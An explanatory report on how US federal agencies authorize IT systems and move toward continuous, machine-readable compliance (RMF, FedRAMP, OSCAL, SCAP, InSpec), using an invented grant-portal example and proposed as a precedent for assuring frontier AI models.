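# Compliance-as-code and continuous authorization in cybersecurity as a precedent for frontier AI assurance

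## How US federal systems get security approval, and why periodic approval fell short

Before a US federal agency runs a computer system, a senior official has to weigh the evidence about its security and accept the remaining risk in writing. For a long time, this approval was based on lengthy written documents and typically lasted up to three years. Since about 2011, the government has been trying to replace it with approval that stays current as the software changes, using two main ideas. Compliance-as-code means expressing requirements, system descriptions and tests in forms that software can read and run. Continuous authorization, which the US defense department uses, is an approval with no expiry date that holds as long as the system's owner keeps up monitoring, active defense and an approved process for releasing software.

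Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, pose a similar problem because developers revise them often and a safety evaluation covers only the version tested. Federal security offices have dealt with this problem for about fifteen years, in a field where the requirements are easier to write down.

### Who approves a system, and what the signature means

The legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA), which Congress passed in 2014 to update a 2002 law. FISMA makes the head of each agency ultimately responsible for protection that matches the harm a breach could do, according to *Fiscal Year 2018-2019 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (2018) from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology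 (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, sets the technical standards. National security systems, which include many military and intelligence ones, have their own related rules.

No agency head can study every system, so the decision falls to an authorizing official. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), the guide to the process, makes this official the only person in the organization who can accept a system's security risk. The official usually controls the system's budget or runs the work that depends on it. At CMS, the agency that oversees Medicare and Medicaid, the chief information officer holds the role. A deputy may handle daily work and contractors may do the testing, but the official cannot delegate the decision or the signature. Only a government employee can hold the post.

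The official signs an authorization to operate (ATO), a formal decision to accept the risk of running a system for a stated use. The document records the decision, its conditions, an end date or review schedule, and any events that would reopen the decision. An official with doubts can limit the number of users, switch off some functions, or approve only a short live test. If the official refuses, a system already running must stop. An ATO shows that the official saw the known weaknesses, accepted the remaining risk and took responsibility for doing so, but it does not certify that the system is secure.

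### One system through the seven steps

NIST's Risk Management Framework (RMF) has seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. An invented example shows how they fit together. A civilian agency is building a web portal where small charities apply for grants. The portal stores names, addresses and bank details and runs on a commercial cloud service. Its developers release new code every week.

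To prepare, the agency names the people responsible, decides how much risk it will tolerate and draws a boundary around the system. The boundary includes the portal's code and database but not the agency-wide login service, which has its own approval. The team then categorizes the portal by how much damage would result if its data leaked, someone altered the data, or the service went down. Stolen bank details would do applicants serious harm, so the team rates the portal as moderate impact, the middle of three levels.

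Next the team selects controls, which are individual security requirements. Most come from a NIST catalog, SP 800-53, which contains more than 1,000. The system's impact level determines which of three starting sets, called baselines, the team uses. The team then tailors the baseline by adding and removing controls and filling in values that NIST leaves open, and it records its reasons. For example, one control requires the agency to disable the accounts of departing staff within a period the agency chooses, which for the portal is one day. The team doesn't have to build every protection itself. The cloud company already guards the buildings that house the servers, so the portal inherits that protection. NIST calls controls that several systems inherit "common controls."

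The team implements the controls and completes the system security plan (SSP), which explains how the system meets each applicable control. For example, the entry for departing staff might be that the personnel office notifies the help desk, which closes their accounts the same day. If the finished system differs from the design, the team has to correct the plan.

An assessor then tests the portal against the plan. For each control, NIST asks the assessor to determine whether the team implemented it correctly, whether it operates as intended, and whether it produces the desired outcome. Suppose the assessor checks thirty people who left in the past six months and finds that two can still log in. The assessor records this in the assessment report, and the portal's owner copies it into the plan of action and milestones, which lists each known weakness with its planned repair and a date. The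 owner may also propose to leave a weakness alone, with a reason.

The authorizing official receives a package containing an executive summary, the security plan, the assessment report and the plan of action. The official signs a three-year ATO for the portal, on the condition that the owner fixes the account problem within sixty days. The last step, monitoring, continues for as long as the portal is in operation. The team tracks changes, retests controls, updates the documents and reports to the official.

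### Why a three-year approval goes stale

The age of the signature would matter little if every team carried out the monitoring step in full. NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010) already included monitoring in the framework, but agencies organized their work around the end of the three-year period. That interval came from a White House circular of November 2000, as OMB's *Enhancing the Security of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2013) notes, and it suited systems that changed slowly.

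At one release a week, the grant portal's developers ship about 156 versions before the ATO expires, and the assessor examined only one of them. Suppose that in week 30 the developers add a separate login for contract support staff. The personnel office has no record of contractors, so nobody notifies the help desk when one leaves. The plan's entry on departing staff is now wrong for contractors, though it still holds for employees. Security staff use the term "drift" for this kind of gap between a running system and its approved description or configuration.

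Under NIST's rules, a significant change, meaning one likely to substantively affect a system's security, can trigger a new review. NIST's examples include a new or upgraded application, a change to network ports and a change to the security controls themselves, but each counts only if it meets that definition. Someone therefore has to judge every release, and the team that wants to ship it usually judges first. Adding a contractor login may not look significant, but many small changes like it can add up to a different system over three years.

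The plan is too long to rewrite every week. *Automating the RMF* (Teuscher, 2025), a field report by an engineer who took several products through a newer, automated approval route, says that plans under the older route for cloud services often run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages. Teuscher had previously worked for a vendor of compliance software and favors automation, so the report is not a neutral source. But even a plan half that length would be hard to keep accurate by hand.

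A system can also become less safe even if its own code doesn't change. A researcher may publish a flaw in a software library that the portal has always used, leaving the agency with more risk than the official accepted. Annual testing only partly addresses this problem. FISMA requires some testing of every system at least once a year, but OMB points out that it does not require a test of every control.

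Officials have made the same complaint. Katie Arrington compared an ATO to "a snapshot in time" while she was acting chief information officer of the defense department (quoted in *Outpaced*, Carroll's 2026 study of military approvals). It is harder to establish how much harm stale approvals did. Carroll looked for government-wide figures on how long approvals take and found none, and OMB's 2013 memorandum gives no count of breaches that a fresher approval would have prevented. The case against periodic approval rests on reasoning like the portal example and on the testimony of people who work in the system.

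### The attempts to keep approval current

According to OMB, the administration made continuous monitoring one of its three cybersecurity priorities in fiscal year 2011. Continuous monitoring means tracking a system's security after approval so that officials can act on current information. NIST's 2011 guide, SP 800-137, gives agencies criteria for deciding how often to check each control. In December 2011, the federal chief information officer set up FedRAMP, a program that assesses a cloud service once so that many agencies can reuse the result.

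In a memorandum of 18 November 2013, OMB told agencies to replace "static, point-in-time" reauthorization with ongoing authorization, under which they would determine and accept security risk on an ongoing basis. Agencies with a working monitoring program would no longer need a separate reauthorization to satisfy the three-year rule. They had until February 2014 to write a monitoring strategy and until the end of fiscal year 2017 to meet all the requirements. The Department of Homeland Security would help through its Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which offered agencies a shared contract for monitoring tools and a common federal dashboard.

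The first phase of that program automated hardware and software inventories, checks of configuration settings and searches for known vulnerabilities. OMB warned in the same memorandum that the dashboard data would not be enough for decisions about all of a system's controls, and that agencies still had to monitor the rest. On the grant portal, such tools would find an unpatched server but would not detect that nobody closes the accounts of departing contractors.

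OMB also ordered NIST to explain by the end of March 2014 how ongoing authorization should work. NIST published the guidance that June, and its main condition was a robust monitoring program, according to FCW's *NIST updates monitoring authorization process* (2014). Two years later OMB (2016) revised the White House circular that had set the three-year rule, and described the revision as a shift from "compliance exercises" to a continuous program based on risk. In October 2018 OMB rescinded the 2013 memorandum while merging several sets of instructions into one. The policy continued because NIST wrote ongoing authorization into the edition of the RMF it published that December.

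Later programs went further in defense and cloud services. In 2018, an Air Force software unit began working under an approval that covered its development process instead of each version, and the defense department issued criteria for such continuous authorizations (cATOs) in 2024. Congress put FedRAMP, the program for cloud services, into law in 2022. OMB's *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (2024) then directed the program to automate its handling of machine-readable security documents and monitoring data. In March 2025, FedRAMP introduced 20x, the newer route that Teuscher tried, which relies on measured outcomes and automated evidence.

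More than ten years after the government required continuous monitoring, Carroll still counts it among the least consistently executed parts of the RMF.

### Four changes that often pass for one

The terms "continuous" and "automated" cover four separate changes, so an agency that has made one of them can easily believe, or claim, that it has made all four.

Automating the paperwork means using software to produce and update the plan, the assessment report and the list of open weaknesses. NIST already allows the package that goes to the official to be a report from such a tool. OSCAL, NIST's set of machine-readable formats for these documents, also supports this automation. Automation saves labor but doesn't ensure that the documents are accurate. The portal's plan could become a well-formed data file and still describe a help desk procedure that misses every contractor.

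In an automated test, a program examines the system itself. A script could compare the portal's active accounts with the lists of current employees and contractors and report any mismatch. It would have caught the week 30 problem if somebody had run it. An agency that runs the script only once a year, just before the assessor's visit, still gets only an annual snapshot, even though the test is automated.

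Under NIST's standard, monitoring is continuous if checks happen often enough to give officials current enough information to make decisions about risk, whether people or machines do the checking. A fast-changing setting may need a check every hour, while a person can inspect the locks on a server room twice a year. Continuous monitoring can also work well alongside an ordinary ATO, with new results arriving every day and an official reviewing them when the three-year authorization ends.

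Under continuous authorization, the official reviews current evidence on a schedule, and immediately when certain events occur, and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. NIST allows a system to move to continuous authorization only after it has passed one complete initial review and a monitoring program is checking its controls with the necessary rigor and frequency. The official then signs a new decision with no end date. For moderate- and high-impact systems, the evidence must also come from someone who meets the agency's rules on independence.

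The first three changes can each happen without the others. Continuous authorization depends on monitoring and, in practice, on automated tests, since NIST considers it unworkable unless machines do a substantial share of the checking. An agency can still grant it on paper and let the monitoring lapse. That would leave the portal worse off than under the old cycle, which at least required a new review every three years. NIST allows the official to set a maximum period for the approval where monitoring is too limited to support an open-ended one, and to withdraw the approval if monitoring fails.

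## Writing controls and system descriptions as data with OSCAL

The grant portal's security plan might run to hundreds of pages of prose, and a program can do little with prose except search it. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) gives each piece of the plan and related documents a labeled place in a structured file. NIST publishes OSCAL in XML, JSON and YAML, and software can convert files between these notations without losing information. JSON, which most web software can read, stores data as nested pairs of names and values.

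### The files and how they connect

OSCAL has a separate format, which NIST calls a model, for each kind of document in the approval process. According to NIST's *Layers and Models*, each file points to the file it depends on, and the pointers eventually lead back to a list of controls.

An OSCAL catalog lists controls, with the wording of each one, the values an agency has to fill in, and the methods for assessing it. NIST publishes SP 800-53 as an OSCAL catalog, without the introductory chapters of the printed version. A control has to be in a catalog before any other OSCAL file can use it.

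A profile is a file that records a baseline and any tailoring. It can draw on several catalogs or import another profile. The agency that runs the grant portal could import NIST's moderate baseline and record only its own changes, so anyone could see where it departed from NIST.

Vendors and in-house teams write component definitions, which describe which controls a product, service or written policy can help satisfy, and with which settings. A component definition can also include test scripts, according to NIST's *OSCAL Implementation Layer*. Platform One, a US defense software program, publishes one for Istio, a tool that manages traffic between the parts of an application. It links Istio to AC-3, the control in NIST's catalog on enforcing access rules. A team that uses Istio can import this text into its own plan as a first draft.

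The system security plan imports the profile and describes how the system implements each control in it. FedRAMP's *Developer Data Bites* (2023), a set of slides for software developers, recommends a separate description for each component involved, such as the firewall and the web server. Plans converted from Word usually have a single block of text per control for the whole system, which OSCAL also permits.

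The remaining files cover the assessment and its follow-up. An assessment plan imports the security plan and sets out which controls and components the assessor will examine, with which tools and when. The assessment results import the assessment plan and record observations (the evidence), risks, and findings (the assessor's conclusions about whether the system satisfies each control). The plan of action and milestones imports the security plan directly and tracks the risks that remain open.

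NIST's *OSCAL Assessment Layers* specifies that one file imports another by referencing it, without copying its content, so the wording of a control stays in one place however many systems use it. NIST also allowed for errors in security plans. An assessor who finds a server that the plan doesn't mention can define it in the assessment file and continue the assessment.

### One control, from requirement to open risk

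The portal's one-day rule for departing staff belongs to control PS-4, personnel termination. The catalog leaves the deadline unspecified, the agency's profile sets it, and the security plan describes the procedure. The two former employees who could still log in are now recorded as an open risk. The invented fragment below combines four files into one, with simplified field names and short identifiers.

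```json
{
  "catalog": {
    "control": { "id": "ps-4", "title": "Personnel Termination" }
  },
  "profile": {
    "import": "catalog",
    "include-control": "ps-4",
    "set-parameter": { "time-period": "one day" }
  },
  "system-security-plan": {
    "import-profile": "profile",
    "statement": {
      "uuid": "plan-071",
      "control-id": "ps-4",
      "description": "Personnel office tells help desk; account closed same day."
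    }
  },
  "plan-of-action-and-milestones": {
    "import-ssp": "system-security-plan",
    "finding": {
      "implementation-statement-uuid": "plan-071",
      "state": "not-satisfied",
      "risk-uuid": "risk-005"
    },
    "risk": {
      "uuid": "risk-005",
      "title": "Two of 30 former employees can still log in"
    },
    "poam-item": {
      "title": "Close accounts of former employees",
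      "risk-uuid": "risk-005"
    }
  }
}
```

A program can start from the open risk, risk-005, and look up the finding that cites that identifier. The finding points to entry plan-071 in the security plan, and that entry names control ps-4. The profile supplies the one-day deadline that the agency missed, and the catalog supplies the original requirement. In real files, controls keep short, readable names, but entries such as plan-071 have a UUID, a 36-character string that software generates so that two entries almost never share one.

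A program can also follow the same links in the other direction. If the agency shortens the deadline to four hours, a program can list every system whose plan relies on PS-4 and every open risk under that control. With Word documents, somebody would have to open and check each plan. NIST also tells developers to give a file a new document identifier and timestamp every time they edit it, so that other tools can detect the change.

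### Inheriting protection from a cloud host

The portal's cloud host has its own approval and security plan, an arrangement NIST and FedRAMP call a leveraged authorization. The portal's plan has to fit with the host's, since some controls are the host's job, some are the customer's, and many need work from both.

*Leveraged Authorizations and Customer Responsibilities* (Ruf, 2020), a set of NIST slides, explains how OSCAL links the two plans. In the host's plan, a "provided" statement describes a protection that customers can rely on, and a "responsibility" statement describes what customers must do themselves. The customer's plan contains an "inherited" entry for the protection and a "satisfied" entry for the responsibility, each citing the identifier of the matching statement in the host's plan. Suppose the portal's host provides a login service on the condition that customers remove their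 former staff from it. If the portal's plan has no "satisfied" entry for that condition, a program that compares the two files can report the gap.

Customers can inherit some controls more fully than others. FedRAMP cites physical security as an example of full inheritance. Access control needs work at every level, from the host's servers up to the application. Under FedRAMP's rules, a cloud provider can't inherit any security policies and has to write its own.

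Automatic matching works only if both plans are in OSCAL and the customer may read the host's plan. FedRAMP therefore advised providers to convert the underlying host's plan first. According to Ruf, the customer typically has no access to the host's plan under FedRAMP. The customer then works from the customer responsibility matrix, a separate list of its duties. If the host still keeps its plan in Word, FedRAMP's reviewers have to compare everything by hand.

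### What a program can check in these files

NIST's *Well-formed Data Formats and Valid OSCAL* calls a file "well-formed" if it follows the syntax rules of its notation. A missing bracket in a JSON file breaks those rules, and any program that reads JSON will report the error. A program can then check a well-formed file against a schema, which formally describes the fields the file must contain and the kind of value that belongs in each. NIST calls the file "valid" if it passes. FedRAMP wrote further rules for its own packages to catch missing or incomplete content that NIST's general schemas allow.

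A file can pass a syntax check and still have broken links. In one published copy of the Platform One file, the identifier given for the organization responsible for Istio differs by one character from the one assigned to Platform One. Both identifiers are correctly formed, but the link has no target. A program could catch this by looking up every reference, but it could not determine from the file whether Istio enforces the access rules described there.

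FedRAMP's rule on inherited controls shows that software can check whether a description is complete without checking whether it is true. In 2024 a developer pointed out that FedRAMP's guide made the description of an inherited control optional, while NIST's format required one and FedRAMP's validation software required at least 32 words. FedRAMP replied in its *OSCAL Developer Data Bites* (2024) that it might split the check in two. A missing or empty description would cause an error, and one shorter than 32 characters would cause only a warning.

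Suppose the portal's plan describes the host's data center with the sentence "Guards check badges at each door." At 33 characters, it would pass even if the host employed no guards, while "Guards check badges" would trigger a warning even if it were accurate. Such a rule saves reviewers from opening a package full of blanks, but an author can satisfy it with padding.

To check whether the description is true, someone has to visit the data center, and a program has to query the live system about the former employees' accounts. OSCAL can store the results of such tests and the scripts that produce them. NIST plans to extend OSCAL's support for automated assessment in version 2.0.

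### Why cloud providers stayed away

FedRAMP says it began working with NIST on OSCAL in 2016, but the OSCAL Foundation, a nonprofit that supports adoption of the format, says the work began in 2018. According to the timeline in the foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), NIST released version 1.0.0 in 2021 and FedRAMP received its first OSCAL submissions in 2022. The timeline labels FedRAMP's OSCAL work "Fresh Start" for 2024 and "Shut Down" for 2025.

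OMB set deadlines in its July 2024 memorandum M-24-15, which also told FedRAMP to automate. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, had eighteen months to start receiving authorization and monitoring documents in machine-readable form, as far as possible. Agencies had two years to ensure their compliance and inventory tools could read and write these documents in OSCAL or a successor that FedRAMP chose. FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* lists these deadlines as 25 January and 25 July 2026. According to a footnote in FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section V. Automation and Efficiency*, PDF and Word files do not count as machine-readable.

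Well before the deadline, the Department of Veterans Affairs announced that it was the first federal agency to submit a system security plan to GSA in OSCAL, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Its security team went through the Word plan section by section, moved the contents into OSCAL fields and generated an identifier for each component. The department said that automation built on OSCAL could get a system approved in as little as a day, compared with more than a year for some systems. It made this forecast at the end of a pilot and had not yet measured any such saving.

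Cloud companies didn't adopt OSCAL. FedRAMP reported in early 2026 that it had processed more than 100 authorizations in 2025 under Rev5, its older control-by-control route, and that none of the submissions used OSCAL. The first pilot of 20x, the newer route, required participants to supply machine-readable material, but none of the formal participants used OSCAL to structure it.

FedRAMP attributed this to a "chicken or the egg problem." Providers produced no OSCAL packages, so agencies had little reason to buy tools that could read them. Providers would have gained little from going first, and even less if their host still used Word. When a developer asked in 2024 whether an OSCAL package would move up the review queue, FedRAMP said no. It expected automated checks to shorten the review, but it had not yet collected figures on how much time they saved.

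The OSCAL Foundation also collected complaints from users that OSCAL is too complex, lacks tools, is very difficult to adopt, and is so flexible that it creates ambiguity. The list is more credible because the foundation exists to promote OSCAL. Knight's *Create Schemas for Each Layer in the Logical Model* describes how an open-source community that writes security controls for cloud services worked around the difficulty by drafting the controls in a simpler format of its own and converting them to OSCAL only on release. A second open-source project soon copied the method.

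The lack of readers can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the FedRAMP 20x pilot had to produce structured data, and FedRAMP itself would read it, yet they chose formats other than OSCAL. For them, the effort of learning OSCAL probably outweighed the benefit of a shared standard. The pilot is weak evidence about the wider market, though, because its participants had volunteered for a route designed to avoid the old paperwork.

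The case for OSCAL is strongest for a company that must satisfy several sets of requirements. The users who spoke to the foundation valued support for multiple frameworks, the ability to layer one organization's changes over a common baseline, and an open, formal standard. NIST's *OSCAL Control Layer* also describes a control mapping model, which records whether a requirement in one framework equals, contains or overlaps a requirement in another. A provider that sells to both hospitals and federal agencies could use this mapping to see which of its existing answers apply to both.

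Claims about speed have less support. NIST's *Open Security Controls Assessment Language OSCAL*, a project page updated in November 2026, says that automation through OSCAL can cut audits from months to minutes, but gives no measurements. A program can trace a thousand links in seconds, but gathering and judging evidence is also slow, and a file format does not remove that work.

### From a proposed deadline to FedRAMP's own format

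In January 2026, the month of GSA's own deadline, FedRAMP proposed requiring machine-readable packages for Rev5. The proposal, RFC-0024, would have barred new applications in any other form from 30 September 2026. Approved services would have had to convert at their next annual assessment after that date, and any that had not complied by 30 September 2027 would have lost their certification.

Under the proposal, FedRAMP would have accepted OSCAL for as long as its maintainers kept working on it and responded to industry. It would also have accepted any public format that at least five certified providers agreed to use and maintain. FedRAMP proposed to drop any approved format that no provider adopted within a year, a test that OSCAL would have failed on the 2025 figures.

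FedRAMP also recommended replacing written descriptions in the packages, where feasible, with "deterministic telemetry," meaning data that software collects directly from a system and that anyone could reproduce by repeating the collection. Text from generative AI would not qualify. If a provider did not generate its diagrams from such data, FedRAMP would attach a warning that they were "artisanal artifacts" and might be unreliable. The underlying complaint dates back to at least 1990, when NIST reviewers, in a passage FedRAMP quoted, could not tell whether agencies' security plans were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement."

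Some observers treated the proposed dates as firm. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *FedRAMP Signals Acceleration of Requirements for Machine-Readable Packages in the Rev5 Process* told cloud vendors to start preparing at once and noted that NIST and industry were already working together through the OSCAL Foundation. But most public comments expressed deep concern about the change's complexity, and nearly all commenters asked for more time.

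FedRAMP backed down on 25 March 2026 in notice NTC-0009, *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). It now planned to require comprehensive machine-readable data only from services in Class D, its new name for high-impact systems. Services in lower classes would supply some structured data and the rest as semi-structured text, but could no longer use Word or Excel. FedRAMP also declined to build conversion software, which it said would require at least three to five times its budget and take several years. It left industry to build the tools and named the OSCAL Foundation as a partner. The foundation had begun publishing baselines and example plans in OSCAL, with one path for companies converting a Word plan and another for those starting from scratch.

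The final rules were different. In June, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of Rev5 Baseline RFCs (RFC-0026 through RFC-0030)* (2026) announced that new documents would replace the system security plan. An overview would describe the service and its boundary, and a Security Decision Record would hold the answers for each control. A configuration guide would replace the customer responsibility matrix, and a simple JSON schema from FedRAMP would replace its old templates. FedRAMP published the Consolidated Rules for 2026 later that month. Its *Security Decision Record* (2026) applies the same JSON requirement to Classes B, C and D, which correspond to low, moderate and high impact.

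| | Proposal RFC-0024 (January 2026) | Notice NTC-0009 (March 2026) | Final rules for the Security Decision Record (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | OSCAL or another approved public format | Comprehensive machine-readable data for high impact; mostly semi-structured text for the rest | JSON that follows FedRAMP's schema, plus a human-readable version |
| New Rev5 applications | 30 September 2026 | 1 January 2027; 1 May 2027 for high impact | 1 January 2027 |
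| Existing Rev5 services | Next annual assessment after 30 September 2026 | Next annual assessment after 1 November 2027 | 1 August 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment that starts after that date |

The final certification rules of FedRAMP (2026) require cloud providers to use JSON documents that are valid against FedRAMP's own schemas wherever a rule comes with one. An OSCAL security plan saved as JSON would fail because it lacks fields that the schema for the new record requires. A provider can still keep its records in OSCAL internally and convert them to FedRAMP's format.

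Since 4 July 2026, FedRAMP (2026) has required agencies' compliance and inventory tools to read and write both OSCAL and JSON. This follows from M-24-15, but cloud providers no longer have to submit anything in OSCAL. Agencies may still find OSCAL useful for their own systems, as Veterans Affairs did. FedRAMP also publishes its rulebook as structured JSON, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026), so software can read the requirements as well as the responses to them.

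FedRAMP describes its schemas as lightweight and flexible, and the first one for the Security Decision Record is very loose. The June 2026 version (FedRAMP, 2026) requires only two fields, a link to the overview document and a list of answers to FedRAMP's requirements, and the list may be empty. The schema defines fields for each control but nests them so that a standard validator ignores them. A file with no controls could therefore pass validation. The schema also permits only three status values, while the written rule lists five. Such faults are likely in an early version of a schema, and FedRAMP can correct them.

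The new schema differs from OSCAL partly by design. It has no field linking a customer's answer to a statement in its host's plan, so the provider describes inheritance in free text and a reviewer has to read it. FedRAMP gave up some automated checking for a format that providers might actually use.

The written rules require more than the schema can enforce. For each Rev5 control, a provider must summarize how it addresses the control, ensures that the measure is appropriate and confirms that the measure works. It must also include an independent assessor's check of both. The provider remains accountable for the accuracy of the whole package, even if an outside firm or a software tool wrote it.

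## Turning a control into a check that a machine can run

FedRAMP's written rules call for a cloud provider to confirm that each security measure works. A data file can store that confirmation, but somebody first has to write a test that examines the system and returns pass or fail. NIST's control catalog contains no such tests. A companion guide, SP 800-53A, splits each control into short statements that an assessor marks as satisfied or not, but leaves organizations to write the scripts for particular products.

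NIST's most detailed advice on writing these tests is in IR 8011, a series of reports that began in 2017. *Testable Controls and Security Capabilities for Continuous Monitoring* (Takamura and Licata, 2025), the draft of a new first volume, treats an automated test as a comparison between the "actual state" that a tool finds on the system and the "desired state" that the organization has specified. In its example, an agency's policy locks an account after three failed logins, and a tool finds a device that allows five. A program can report the mismatch only if someone has recorded the limit of three as data and decided how large a difference counts as a failure.

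### From one sentence to a pass or fail

Suppose the agency that runs the grant portal wants to check every night that it meets the requirement "all accounts use multi-factor authentication." Under this requirement, users need a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a hardware key. The details and numbers in this example are invented.

An engineer first has to interpret the sentence. "Use" could mean that the account has a second factor registered, that the login service demands one every time, or that the latest login included one. Someone who has registered a phone may still get in with only a password if the service never asks for the second factor. "All accounts" might include the one that the nightly backup program uses, even though the program can't respond to a phone prompt.

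FedRAMP leaves many such decisions to cloud providers. The 20x route sets out Key Security Indicators, security capabilities that a provider must demonstrate with evidence. FedRAMP's guidance page, *Key Security Indicators*, is "intentionally vague" about the activities behind each indicator because cloud services differ so much. It tells providers to start by asking how they already produce the outcome, where and when that happens, and which data they could measure. For its own check, the agency decides that the login service must require an approved second factor from every account that a person can use, with a separate rule for accounts used by programs.

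Next, the engineer needs a list of everything the requirement applies to, and it should come from a source other than the tool that runs the test. The agency's directory lists 400 accounts that people can use, including those of contractors. The list may be incomplete, because an administrator can create an account directly on a database server without entering it in the directory. Takamura and Licata's sample test for unauthorized hardware addresses a similar problem by comparing the devices found on the network with those the organization has authorized. Any device that is on the network but not authorized is a finding. The agency could compare the accounts on each server with the directory in the same way.

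The data source also affects what the check can show. Login records show what happened, but they omit accounts that nobody used this month. The agency also chooses settings in the login service, which a program can read every night. These settings cover idle accounts too, but they only show what is supposed to happen.

The test is short. For each account, the program looks up the login rule that applies and checks whether it requires an approved second factor. Setting the failure condition takes more thought. The agency might fail the whole control over one bad account, or give new employees a day to register a phone. It also has to decide what happens when the program finds no data for an account in the directory. The safest choice is a third result, "unknown," which counts against the score until someone resolves it. If the code skips these accounts, the score leaves them out.

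As evidence, the agency stores the time of each run, the version of the test, the list of accounts the test should have covered, the raw data from the login service and the result for each account. An assessor can use these records to recalculate the score and see which accounts went into it, which a screenshot of the final percentage would not allow.

Finally, someone has to respond to failures. Takamura and Licata recommend assigning possible responses and a responsible role to each test. When a tool finds an unauthorized device, for example, the device's manager can remove it, the person who maintains the authorized list can add it, or a senior official can accept the risk. For the login check, the help desk enrolls or disables failing accounts within a day, and the owner of the login service investigates missing data. Only the authorizing official can accept a lasting exception. The draft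 describes the objective of continuous monitoring as "to respond to identified risks, not just to display results or generate reports."

### How a 99.5% score leaves out 22 accounts

On the first night, the program retrieves data for 380 of the 400 accounts. Of these, 378 pass and two fail. The dashboard divides the passes by the number of accounts tested and displays 99.5%. The missing 20 accounts belong to contract support staff. They use the separate login that the developers added in week 30, which nobody connected to the check.

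| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate among tested accounts | 378 ÷ 380 | 99.5% |
| Share of accounts tested (coverage) | 380 ÷ 400 | 95.0% |
| Share of all accounts shown to comply | 378 ÷ 400 | 94.5% |

Two accounts have failed and 20 are untested, so the agency has no proof of compliance for 22 accounts. If all 20 untested accounts had a second factor, 398 of the 400 accounts would comply, which is again 99.5%, so the dashboard is showing the best possible case. The true figure could be as low as 94.5%, and the accounts a tool misses are often ones that somebody set up outside the normal process.

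Worse coverage can improve the score. If the agency moved the two failing accounts to the contractor login, the program would find 378 accounts, pass all of them and display 100%. Security would be no better, and the program would no longer flag the two accounts.

Takamura and Licata call coverage "completeness" and warn that an incomplete measure "tends to bias the results by underestimating total risk." They recommend testing the data separately and raising an alarm when completeness falls below a threshold the organization sets. A second alarm covers timeliness, the share of items with data from the required period. If the agency required 98% completeness, the first night's 95% would set off the alarm, and staff would know not to rely on the 99.5%.

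The draft also says that an automated test can replace a manual one once it is at least as complete and as timely. Suppose a clerk at the agency checks all 400 accounts by hand every three months. The nightly program is far more timely, but it misses the contractors, so by the draft's standard the clerk should keep checking until someone connects the second login service.

### Trying to log in without the second factor

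Even with full coverage, the nightly check only reads a setting, and a setting can be correct without having the intended effect. Suppose the portal also has a mobile app that connects through its own interface, which accepts a name and password without applying the login rule. All 378 accounts would still pass the check, but anyone who stole an account's password could get into that account through the app.

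A test of effectiveness tries to log in without the second factor. The team creates a test account with no access to real data, and a program enters the correct password on the website, the app and every other login route. The test passes only if every route refuses entry and the program can log in when it supplies both factors. The second condition is needed because an expired password or a service outage would also cause a refusal, even if the control didn't work.

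This test gives the agency evidence that the protection works, which is what FedRAMP wants Key Security Indicators to measure. But it only shows what happens when the test account logs in by each route. If an administrator has exempted a senior manager from the second factor, the login test won't reveal it, but the check of individual settings should. The agency therefore needs both the settings check to cover the accounts and the login test to cover the routes. Neither shows whether an employee would approve a login request that an attacker had triggered.

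### Configuration scanners

Many requirements concern settings in widely used products, so agencies can share the tests for them. The Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) is a set of standards for writing these tests in a form that different scanners can run. NIST published version 1.4 in June 2026 in *Technical Specification for the Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP)* (Prisaca, Quinn and colleagues, 2026). Within SCAP, XCCDF is the language for writing checklists, OVAL is for describing tests, and OCIL is for writing questions for a person to answer.

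The US defense department publishes a configuration rulebook, called a Security Technical Implementation Guide (STIG), for each of many products. For a Linux server, a scanner loads the machine-readable (SCAP) version of the STIG, reads the server's settings and marks each rule as passed or failed. This version often leaves out some rules. NIWC Atlantic (2025), a Navy engineering center that makes one of these scanners, counted 6,102 rules across 38 STIGs in March 2025. Automated tests existed for 4,433 of them, or 73%, and people had to check the other 1,669.

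The share varies widely by product. Automated tests covered all 41 rules for Microsoft's Defender antivirus software but only 6 of 97 in one checklist for Cisco routers, probably because many router rules depend on how a site lays out its network. The overall share has likely risen since. *NIWC Atlantic Overhauls National SCAP Standards to Secure Defense Networks* (O'Neill, 2026) reports a 25% increase in automated STIG checks with the new version, but the article comes from NIWC Atlantic itself and gives no totals.

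### Test languages

An engineer can also write tests in a language designed for the purpose, such as InSpec, whose tests an assessor can follow. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government, built its Security Automation Framework (SAF) around InSpec. The framework covers configuring a system securely, testing it with InSpec, converting the results to a common format and displaying them in a viewer called Heimdall. People can then add the results of manual checks, a step called attestation.

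MITRE's *SCAP, SAF© and Security Compliance Automation* (2023), a slide deck that recommends SAF, compares a SCAP scan with InSpec results on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7. The SCAP scan covered 178 of the STIG's 246 rules, so a score based only on those would omit 68 rules. The InSpec results listed all 246, including rules that didn't apply to the system. A machine didn't necessarily test every listed rule, but readers can see that the untested rules exist.

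The slides also show a disagreement over a single setting. One rule limits the encryption methods, or ciphers, that a server may use for remote logins. The server listed the three approved ciphers in a different order from the one in the SCAP test, which required an exact match and failed it. The InSpec test passed it. A simplified InSpec test of this kind might look like this:

```ruby
control "approved-ciphers" do
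  title "Remote login uses only approved ciphers"
  approved = ["aes128-ctr", "aes192-ctr", "aes256-ctr"]
  configured = sshd_config.params["ciphers"].first.split(",")
  describe configured do
    it { should be_in approved }
  end
end
```

The third line sets the desired state, and the fourth reads the actual state from the server's configuration file. The test passes if every configured cipher is on the approved list, in any order. MITRE considers the SCAP result an error, which is correct only if the rule allows any order. If the order is meant to put the strongest cipher first, the SCAP result is correct and the InSpec test is too lenient. The two tools gave different results because their authors had interpreted the requirement differently.

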